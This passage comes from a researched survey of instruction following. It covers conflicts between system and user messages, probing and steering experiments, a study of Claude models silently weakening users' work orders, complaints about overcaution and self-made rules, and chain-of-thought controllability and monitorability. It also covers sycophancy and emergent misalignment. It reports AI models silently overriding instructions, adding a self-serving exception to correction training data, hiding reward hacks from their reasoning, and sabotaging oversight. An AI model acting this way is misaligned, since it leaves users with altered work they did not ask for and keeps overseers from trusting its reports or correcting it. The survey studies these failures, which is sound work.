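They measured the effect on four existing tests with much more realistic conflicts. Their measure, the conflict resistance rate, is the model's performance with a conflict divided by its performance on the same task without one. A model that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when a lower-ranked message interferes has a rate of 75%. Training raised the average rate by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5 9B and by 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, which started out better. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed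 little, rising 1.7 points for Qwen and falling 1.1 for Gemma.

The rate rose in all ten categories of conflict that Chen and colleagues tested, even though the training used only English text-processing instructions in system and user messages. In one test, a user asked for an analysis of a code repository in which one file contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the trained model summarized the repository and asked the user whether to run the installer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training teaches a model to treat the higher-ranked message as an operation to perform and the lower-ranked one as the material to perform it on.

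Adding these examples to 6,306 pairs from HieraSuite also improved results, by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma. This comparison is less convincing because the combined set was two and a half times as large, so adding any other 9,544 examples might have produced some of the gain.

Some resistance rates went above 100%, which means the model did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers call this fault over-defense and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained model. The original rule against trusting lower-ranked messages remains hard to teach, and in July 2026 some OpenAI agents took messages from other agents as permission to override their security instructions.

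### Reading the winner from inside the model

A model that disobeys its system message might have no internal trace of the conflict, or it might represent the conflict but resolve it the wrong way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, August 2026) looked for such a trace. The researchers wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose, and put one of each pair in the system message and the other in the user's message. Eight models met at least 94% of the constraints when there was no conflict, but when there was one, they followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time.

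Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate. The researchers recorded its internal signals at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything, and fitted a *linear probe*, which predicts one outcome if a weighted sum of the signals is above a threshold. The best probe predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Some conflicts usually go the same way, so a classifier given only the constraints and the wording of the two messages reached 80%. The signals therefore carry information about the outcome beyond those features. Probes on Qwen 2.5 7B and gpt-oss 20B did almost as well.

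To test whether these signals cause the outcome or only predict it, the researchers added a fixed set of numbers to the signals in layer 12 while the model wrote its response. They got these numbers by training a separate probe for each of four conflicts and averaging the four probes. Adding them raised obedience to the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only coherent responses. Obedience rose above 65% in six of the eight combinations of conflict and direction but stayed very low in the other two.

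Adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. A developer could perhaps use a probe to warn that a response is about to break the system message, but steering is a much less dependable way to correct the response. The steering experiment also covers only one old model and four differences of format or style, so its results may not apply to conflicts about safety.

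Balp-Straffon and colleagues also compared how often a model obeyed the system message with how often it followed the first of two conflicting instructions in a single user message. The rate was higher for the system message by 45 points in Gemma 4 31B and by 20 in gpt-oss 20B, but lower by 29 in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers call models like Llama 3.1 8B "anti-hierarchy". Part of its deficit may come from putting the instructions in separate messages rather than from the system role. Laddha and colleagues found that the first of two instructions loses much of its advantage when the two are in separate messages, even when neither is a system message.

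### When an instruction goes against habit

A model may also fail to follow a clear instruction because the task looks like one it normally does differently. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (July 2026), Farajidizaji and Raina gave five Qwen3.5 models familiar tasks with unusual instructions. The models had to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem.

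They calculated a failure rate from the questions that a model answered correctly under the normal instruction. If *y* is the correct answer, the rate is

P(answer under the unusual instruction = *y* | answer under the normal instruction = *y*)

If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly when asked to, and still answers 600 of those 800 correctly when told to choose a wrong answer, its failure rate is 75%. The other 200 questions are excluded because the model might get them wrong by not knowing the answer rather than by following the instruction.

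Larger models failed much less often on some tests, but not on all. On a reading test for middle-school students, the failure rate was 96% for the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, and 4% for the largest, with 27 billion. On two sets of science questions, the rate fell from 80% and 71% to about 1%. But on one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model solved 97% and still failed to double the answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter model.

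The design was hard on small models. The prompts told them to give only the answer, and for multiple-choice questions the researchers read the choice directly from the scores for the first token. A model therefore had to work out the right option and avoid it without writing out its reasoning. The small models might have done better with room to reason. The results still matter for anyone who runs a small model on a phone or in a simple application. A teacher who wants plausible wrong answers for a quiz could get the correct one instead, and an ordinary accuracy test would not detect this problem.

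### When an instruction goes against a pattern

Base models continue patterns, and post-training does not remove this tendency. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, measured its strength by giving models an instruction and then a conversation in which the assistant had already broken it. For instance, the user asks for "USA" as the answer to every question. The researchers then insert 1 to 50 exchanges in which the assistant answers "EU", and ask the model another question.

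Some versions of the test used a fixed phrase like this one, while others used a real task, such as translating into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed phrase (%) | Real task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 57 |
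| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 64 | 92 |
| Hermes 4 70B, no reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Hermes 4 70B, with reasoning | 68 | 60 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

Camassa and Shiller also report 17% for GPT-5.2 on fixed phrases without reasoning, but reasoning made a large difference whichever figure is used. Only six of the 13 models in the main set, which ran without the added reasoning, still followed the instruction more than half the time after three contrary replies with a fixed phrase. A model's general ability did not predict whether it would keep following the instruction. Nobody has explained why Llama 3.3, an old model, did so much better than the rest on fixed phrases.

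Repeating identical text seems to be what makes models fail to follow the instruction, rather than a failure to engage with the question. To find out why real tasks were easier than fixed phrases, the researchers tested three models under two further conditions. When the models had to read each question but answer only "science" or "humanities", they did about as badly as with fixed phrases. When they wrote a few sentences about a fixed topic and could ignore the question, they did at least as well as on real tasks.

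A user who has seen fifty wrong answers without objecting may no longer care about the original instruction, so a model that continues the pattern could be making a sensible guess. This explanation is much less plausible when a model stops following the instruction after one or two wrong answers, as GPT-5.2 often did.

Models may get worse at following instructions in long conversations because their own earlier violations serve as examples. Camassa and Shiller's experiment also shows that a pattern of violations can have this effect, but all of their inserted replies broke the instruction in the same way, which would influence a model more than a few scattered mistakes. An application could reduce the risk by correcting or deleting a reply that breaks a rule before the conversation continues. Attackers exploit the same weakness by inventing a history in which the assistant has already complied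 with harmful requests.

What the instruction asks for matters too, at least in some models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use a fixed phrase that stated something true or professed a love of being helpful, and the pattern was the opposite, it followed 87% of the instructions. When the instruction asked for the opposite and the pattern was the true or helpful phrase, it followed 6%. Llama 3.3 showed almost no difference between the two cases. Training that gives a model stable values can thus make it harder to divert from them, but can also make it less likely to follow a harmless instruction to say something it normally wouldn't.

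### When a model substitutes its own judgment

A more serious version of this problem arises in paid work. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful work orders from 12 areas of business. One such order was to draft payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. To meet the standard, a model had to either write what the user asked for or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. A *silent override* is a response that weakens or alters the instruction without flagging the change.

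Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 62 of the 145 prompts, or 42.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 43, or 29.7%. The other 13 models together did it in 5.8% of cases. The next highest rates were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The Claude figures count responses that failed to complete as containing no override. Without those responses, the rates are 46.3% and 35.8%.

Overrides were concentrated in sensitive work. In law, human resources, healthcare operations and finance, the two Claude models overrode between 65% and 71% of the instructions. The published percentages are consistent with 12 or 13 prompts in each of these areas. If so, the rate in the other eight areas was about 20%. A company's own rate will therefore depend heavily on what it asks for, and one that mostly wants routine code changes can expect a rate well below the overall 43%.

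The author appears to be the Waseem AlShikh who co-founded Writer and is its chief technology officer. Writer sells its own language models to large companies, so it competes with Anthropic for this kind of work. Its platform also supports other companies' models, according to AI Engineer's *When Vectors Break Down* (2025), which makes its interest less one-sided. That interest could affect the grading, because deciding whether a draft has "weakened" an instruction takes much more judgment than counting words. A lawyer might see a standard protective clause where another reader sees an override. A difference as large as 36% against 6% is unlikely to come from chance, but a different grader could find a smaller or larger one, and outsiders should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figures.

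AlShikh also challenged the model about 65 of the Claude overrides, over four turns each. It admitted to substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of cases, and deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats in 20.0%. The admissions add little to what a comparison of the instruction and the draft already shows, because a model will usually apologize to an annoyed user even when its choice was a good one, as Breunig (2026) points out in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*.

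### Explanations for silent changes

Users had complained of similar behavior in the weeks before. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a dating company founder who said that Claude had agreed to add a filter for skin tone, then later removed it without reporting the change. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes a less contentious case from a safety researcher. Lundqvist wanted training documents that would make a model believe it accepts correction even in extreme cases, but Claude Opus 5.5 added an exception for changes that the model finds abhorrent. The experiment then failed on this point, and Lundqvist discovered the clause only by pressing for an explanation.

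Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage work. A spokesperson said some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it made for itself during long tasks. The company is trying to reduce this, and says users can ask Claude to review and remove such rules. Overcaution could explain the dating company's case, but it fits AlShikh's results less well, because most of those work orders seem to have needed only a single draft.

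Some distrust comes from Anthropic's decision to release Claude Fable 5 in June with safeguards that made the model less effective at some AI development work without telling the user. Anthropic apologized after an outcry and withdrew the safeguards. For Fable 5.2, it instead limited certain AI research skills during training, announced the change, and said that it does not alter these skills while the model is in use.

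Breunig offers a more ordinary explanation. Companies train models to finish long jobs without asking many questions, so a model makes many choices the user never sees. In Breunig's experiments, a passing remark could lead Claude to change several variables before the next run. GPT and GLM models did similar things, and written instructions to change one variable at a time largely fixed the problem. This accounts well for unrequested changes in general, but it doesn't explain why Claude made so many more of them than other leading models, or why they clustered in law and human resources, where a cautious model is most likely to object.

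### What control should mean when the parties disagree

A silent override is worse for the user than a refusal. After a refusal, the user can rephrase the request, write the clause themselves or use another model, but a user who doesn't know the contract was altered may sign it. A silent override also fails the third test of control from the start of this subject, that nothing else changes unasked, and an ordinary check of format or length won't detect the failure.

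The best argument for hiding a change is that a malicious user can learn from an open refusal what to work around. But Anthropic made its Fable 5 interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry visible to users, and hid its safeguards for AI development. If a company can be open where misuse could be most dangerous, secrecy is hard to justify for payment terms. A model may have good reasons not to help, as the dating filter shows, but declining openly would have served those reasons just as well and left the company with an accurate idea of its own product.

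Models' responses currently seldom mention conflicts between instructions. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, a keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the responses that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. This figure excludes responses in which the model stopped without choosing, so it doesn't measure how often responses requested clarification.

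Flagging also has drawbacks. Users dislike constant interruptions, and a recommendation can sway them even when they can see it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyze data with an AI agent that randomly favored one of two defensible choices. The specialists went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their decisions. A vague warning at the end of a document would therefore do little to help users decide for themselves. AlShikh's standard is better because the user gets the draft as requested and can see each proposed change beside it.

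When a developer and a user want incompatible things, they cannot both have full control of the model. The developer should be able to set limits and rely on them, and the user should be able to direct everything within those limits, though neither needs a model that does whatever it is told. People do need to be able to predict which instruction will win and to tell from the response when theirs has lost. For example, a bank may want its chatbot to keep the system message private, but the chatbot can still tell a customer that it can't write poems there.

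A test of control should therefore record whether the model followed the higher-priority instruction, openly declined to, or departed from it without notice. Combining the last two into one failure rate hides the fact that silent departures require much more checking. At the 5.8% rate of the other 13 models, a company that orders 100 drafts would expect about six silent departures and would have to check all 100 drafts to find them. If the model reliably flagged its departures, the company would need to check only those six.

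## Getting the model's reasoning to follow instructions

Most leading models now write a chain of thought before they answer. If a user asks for a dinner menu in under 100 words, the model might use the chain of thought to list dishes, draft a menu, count the words and cut a few. Reasoning first usually makes current models better at following instructions about the answer. But many models are very bad at following instructions about the chain of thought itself, such as a request to reason in French, and researchers disagree about whether developers should try to fix that.

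### Does reasoning make the answer more obedient?

The simplest way to test whether reasoning helps a model follow instructions is to run the same model with reasoning on and off. When Xu and colleagues did this on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and the 9-billion-parameter version's from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B always reasons, but its score rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them.

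The 9-billion-parameter model with reasoning therefore beat the 27-billion-parameter model without it, but used between two and three times as much computation. Reasoning lengthened the Qwen models' responses from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100, and computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size.

However, in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added constraints to mathematics problems and found that longer chains of thought, and training aimed at reasoning, often made models worse at complying. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also describes ways reasoning can hurt instruction following. But the evidence was mixed even then. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about complicated instructions, and on one test that adds constraints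 level by level, the gains were larger at the harder levels.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because turning reasoning off in a finished model is a different comparison from testing a model before and after reasoning training. Suppose a model meets 60% of constraints before the training, and afterwards meets 40% with reasoning off and 55% with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on raises its score by 15 points, but it still scores 5 points lower than before the training. ComplexIF therefore can't rule out that reasoning training made instruction following somewhat worse. For someone using a current model, though, the on-off comparison is the useful one, and it favors turning reasoning on when a request has several conditions.

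### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

Training only for correct answers could plausibly make a model worse at following instructions. Suppose a prompt asks for the solution to a mathematics problem in under 100 words, but the verifier checks only the final number. Of the model's ten attempts, five keep to the limit, and two of those get the right number. The other five exceed it, and four of those are right, perhaps because they had more room for the working.

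Under GRPO, which compares each attempt with the group's average, a right answer here gets an advantage of 0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. Attempts that follow the word limit average −0.41, and those that break it average +0.41. The update will therefore tend to make the model ignore word limits, even though the reward doesn't penalize following them. If the limit had no effect on accuracy, the two averages would be equal, and training would still do nothing to preserve obedience.

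Developers can fix this by also rewarding the model for following constraints, as Pyatkin and colleagues did. But these rewards normally apply only to the answer, so the chain of thought can take whatever form leads to a good answer.

### Instructions about the chain of thought

In March 2026, OpenAI measured how well models can follow instructions about their own reasoning. The test, called CoT-Control, is described in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* and has over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing test, in an area such as science or software engineering, with one instruction about the reasoning. The instruction might be to use only lowercase letters, avoid a certain keyword or add a given word to every sentence.

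The 13 models followed instructions about their chain of thought between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They seem to have understood the instructions, since they often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking one and then kept breaking it. They were much better at following such instructions in their answers.

Larger models did somewhat better, but longer reasoning made compliance worse. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for METR, found the same for the GPT-OSS models. With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 120B thus follows instructions better in its answers but worse in its chain of thought. This may be partly because small failure rates add up over many sentences, as they do over many constraints. A model that follows a rule in 99% of its sentences will write 200 sentences without a violation only 13% of the time.

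Habit is another part of the explanation. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that some models begin their reasoning with the same stock words almost regardless of the instruction. The instruction made compliant openings more likely, but they remained very rare. A low score may therefore partly reflect difficulty producing a compliant opening, and if so, it understates how well the model can control the rest of its reasoning.

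The low scores may not last. According to Nishimura-Gasparian, OpenAI's models rose from 2.6% with GPT-5 to 6.0% with GPT-5.1 and 15.4% with GPT-5.2, and the company seemed unsure why. In October, Cheng posted a chart in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) on which Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any other current model. This is only a forum comment, but it is a reason not to assume that other companies' models fall within OpenAI's range.

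The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In the March work, training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on mathematics cut its score by more than a factor of ten. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this kind of control. These findings could both be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding correct maths answers does not encourage a model to reason in lowercase when instructed to, but training on a wide range of instructions might also improve how well it follows instructions about its chain of thought.

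A little direct training can make a model's reasoning follow instructions more often. Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four open-weight models on 240 examples of reasoning that followed an instruction. On CoT-Control, which was not the source of the examples, average compliance rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but because there were so few examples, the training probably brought out an ability the models already had rather than teaching a new one.

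### Correcting a few tokens at a time

A more thorough method can make a model follow such instructions nearly all the time, at least for the kinds it has practiced. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, correct the model's own reasoning at the points where it goes wrong:

1. The model attempts a problem with an instruction about its reasoning.
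2. An editor, which is either a program or GPT-5, finds the first violation and replaces as little text as possible.
3. The model continues from the corrected text.
4. The editor and the model repeat this until the whole response complies, or the researchers discard the example after ten rounds.

In one example, the model must reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor replaces some of the English with a little Chinese, repeating this if necessary, until the model continues in Chinese by itself. The model then gives its answer in Chinese too, which requires one more correction.

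If *s* is all the text before a violation and *y*\* is the correction, the training loss is

L = −log π(*y*\* | *s*)

where π is the model in training. Only the corrections count towards this loss, and they average fewer than two tokens each. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior on the text in between.

The researchers trained Qwen3 32B on six kinds of instruction, including word limits, reasoning entirely in capitals and avoiding commas. They trained one version on a fixed set of corrections and another on fresh corrections to the mistakes the model was still making. The table shows, as percentages, how often the reasoning complied and the model's score on olympiad mathematics with no instruction about its reasoning.

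| Training | Practiced kinds of instruction | New kinds of instruction | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on the whole corrected responses | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT on GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO, rewarding compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Corrections only, fixed set | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Corrections only, fresh | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The second and fifth rows use the same corrected responses and differ mainly in whether the loss covers every token or only the corrections. If 20 tokens in a 2,000-token response are corrected, ordinary SFT gives them 1% of the weight, and the rest of the training mostly teaches the model to write what it would have written anyway.

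Training Qwen on GPT-5's responses worked well for compliance but lowered its mathematics score by 18 points, possibly because copying another model's way of reasoning disrupted its own. The original model never complied with an instruction to reason in JSON, so GRPO had no compliant responses to reward, and compliance was still 0% after GRPO training. Training on fresh corrections raised it to 95%.

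The 97% figure covers only the six kinds of instruction used in training. On three new kinds, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one, the same model complied 34% of the time. The fixed set of corrections did twice as well on these, so it is probably the better choice for a developer who can't predict what users will ask for.

Yakovleva and colleagues also tested whether control over reasoning can improve the answer. They trained Qwen3 to draft a response, check it against the user's constraint and revise it if necessary. Compliance rose from 85% to 96% on IFEval prompts with one constraint of a type used in training. On prompts with one constraint of another type, it went from 93% to 91%, a difference too small to mean much.

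The model was worse at noticing mistakes than at fixing them. Of 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, it flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it repaired about one bad draft in nine. Telling a model to check its work therefore helps little with constraints it is bad at checking.

### Should the reasoning be controllable?

Users have good reasons to want this control. An accountant might want the model to list its assumptions before calculating, and a company might need reasoning in a fixed format that its auditors can read. Yakovleva and colleagues add that such instructions could stop the model from taking known shortcuts or make it run a check it would otherwise skip.

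The argument against training a model's reasoning to follow instructions is that it could weaken oversight. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that people can read a chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They call this kind of monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's March paper therefore treats models' poor control over their reasoning as good news, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise it reliably either.

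Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, and its reasoning looks innocent in 95% of the good runs and 20% of the bad ones. An overseer who sees innocent-looking reasoning can then lower their estimate of the chance of misbehavior from 10% to 2.3%. If the model can shape its reasoning to look innocent in 80% of the bad runs, the estimate falls only to 8.6%, and the overseer learns very little from reading the reasoning.

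Van Deventer and colleagues compared 12 models and found that following a formatting instruction may draw on the same ability as concealment for some instructions but not others. In a test on physics questions, models that were better at adding material to their reasoning or changing its style tended to have more informative reasoning, while those better at leaving words out tended to have less informative reasoning. The pattern did not hold across all six of their tests, and 12 models is a small sample. Still, a single controllability score can mix a harmless skill with a worrying one, so testers should report the two separately.

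Training the chain of thought for any purpose also risks making it reveal less about the model's behavior. Cheng quotes a safety document for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which reports that in a small experimental run that put training pressure on the reasoning, the share of reward hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning. It found no clear harm, but it still aims to avoid the practice because it expects enough of this pressure to make reasoning less informative.

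Not all training on reasoning has this effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded the chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped in all three. Yakovleva and colleagues did not measure whether their corrections made reasoning more or less informative, but they acknowledge that someone could use their method to suppress reasoning that matters for safety.

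Avoiding such training may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. The system card for OpenAI's Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought reveals less about misbehavior than earlier models' did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

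For now, developers of the most capable models have more to lose than to gain from training the reasoning to follow instructions. Users can get much of the benefit by asking for the assumptions, steps or checks in the answer, where models already follow instructions far better. These may not match how the model reached its conclusion, but the accountant can still check them. The risk is lower for a small model that only sorts invoices, since nobody is likely to rely on its reasoning to catch serious misbehavior. A developer who does train a model's reasoning to follow instructions should test how informative that reasoning is before and after, because a compliance score doesn't measure this.

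## Finding what else the tuning changed

Tuning that achieves its purpose often changes other things. A model may get worse at tasks outside its training, give less varied answers, start flattering its users, or give malicious answers on subjects that never appeared in the training data. Developers can find these side effects by comparing the model before and after tuning, but only in the behaviors they think to test.

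### Why side effects are normal

Training examples show what a model should do on some requests but not on others. Suppose someone trains a model on 6,000 pieces of bad advice about car maintenance. The model could fit these examples by giving bad advice only about cars or by giving bad advice about everything. The training loss is the same for both, because every example is about cars. Which behavior the model learns depends on which one training can reach more easily from the original weights.

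This is sometimes useful, and it is why a model fine-tuned only on poems can answer a request for a recipe. But to choose how the model behaves in cases the examples don't settle, a developer has to add more examples or some other pressure.

### Comparing before and after

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give one of the more careful procedures for finding harmful side effects. Their test, EMERGE, covers eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It works as follows:

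1. Collect about 400 test questions for each behavior.
2. Remove questions on the same subject as the training data. If a model trained on insecure code writes malware, that is the trained behavior and not a side effect.
3. Give the remaining questions to the model before and after tuning, and have two judge models score the responses.
4. Train a control model on the same prompts with good answers. If it changes just as much, the bad answers were not the cause.
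5. Measure ability, coherence and refusals separately, since a confused model can give a harmful answer by mistake.

If a model shows a behavior at rate *r* before tuning and *r*′ afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A rise from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, because the rate has covered half the distance to 100%. A rise from 0% to 20% gives only 0.2. This measure adjusts for behaviors that have little room to increase, but it also makes changes in common behaviors look large. Before tuning, the models in the study answered 46% to 70% of the deception questions deceptively, so the raw rates are useful too.

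### Lost ability

Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that reinforcement learning had made their models worse than GPT-3 at several tasks. Scores fell on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French. They called such losses an "alignment tax", and warned that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable but less well-behaved models.

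To reduce the losses, they kept training on the old task alongside the new one. They added a term to the usual objective, which became

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(*z*)]

Here *z* is a passage of pre-training text, and γ sets the weight of the added term, which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Adding it made the drops in test scores smaller on all the tests without making labelers like the answers less. HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's, though scores on the other three tests stayed below.

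Increasing β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, worked less well. It cut the reward substantially, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to the training prompts, so it does little to preserve its behavior on other kinds of text.

More recent models can also lose ability. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA to tune eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets, then averaged their scores on science questions, school mathematics and IFEval. Six models ended within 1.7 points of their original averages, but Gemma 3 4B lost 5.9 points and Ministral 3 14B lost 6.7. Serious damage may not lower these averages. Qwen3 8B's average rose by one point, but the share of its free-form responses that were coherent fell by 26.5 points.

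### Lost range

A model can keep its skills and still become less flexible. Suppose a prompt contains one person's answers to twenty survey questions, and the model has to predict the next answer. The examples give the model new information about this person rather than bring out a skill it already has, so it must adjust its predictions to fit. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call this ability *in-context steerability* in *Spectrum Tuning*.

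They compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on more than 90 tasks of this sort. The post-trained version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. On ordinary ability tests, also with examples in the prompt, the post-trained versions did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. So they can still learn from examples, but the examples seem less able to override the predictions they would otherwise make.

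Post-trained models also repeat themselves. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 requests that each have many correct answers and collected 100 responses to each. The table gives averages over the three model families. The last row shows how far a model's probabilities were from a target, such as the real spread of opinion in a survey, so lower is better.

| Measure | Base | Post-trained | Spectrum Tuning |
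|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Different valid answers, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Different valid answers, description and examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Distance from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

When the prompt contained only a description, the base models seldom gave a valid answer. The post-trained models usually did, but they often repeated the same one. When the prompt included examples, the base models produced about twice as many different valid answers as the post-trained models.

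The formula for preference tuning suggests how this could happen. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two good stories, and a reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. With β at 0.05, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of the first story by e^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, so it writes that one 88% of the time. The small difference in reward removes most of the variety. Sorensen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for examples to override, or focus too much on tasks with a single right answer.

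Their remedy is to fine-tune a base model on many outputs from the same source, such as one person's opinions or draws from one random process, placed in random order after a description. Only the outputs count toward the loss. Because the next output can't be predicted exactly, the model minimizes its loss by learning how likely each possible output is and updating those probabilities as more examples arrive. On new tasks, the tuned model was usually as steerable as the base model and sometimes more so.

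The tuned models did worse than the standard post-trained versions on general ability tests and often ignored requirements such as "In five words". The method suits someone who wants synthetic data or a simulated survey rather than a better general assistant. A person who wants varied ideas from a normal chatbot could start by asking for several answers in one prompt, which reduced repetition in several papers cited by Sorensen and colleagues.

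### Unwanted manner

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system message on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published this early assessment a week after releasing the update.

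For example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main reward's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither reward has changed and user ratings still count for less than half.

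Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because the other results were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training had rewarded, and people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly there too. A useful check would have needed a measure that flattery can't raise, such as whether the model still disagrees with a user who is wrong.

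### Broad change from narrow data

One side effect is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. When they asked the model about unrelated matters, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity.

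The effect did not appear in their controls, which were trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational (Giordani, 2025, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*). Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and what the data implied about the assistant's reasons also seemed to matter. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that experts surveyed beforehand did not predict the result.

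The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and personal finance. Every set caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car advice gave robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money as its first three suggestions. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. In training sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong.

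Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for wrong answers, it became misaligned, and its chain of thought sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy" character. Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not raise the main misalignment score, but it increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

#### How common is it?

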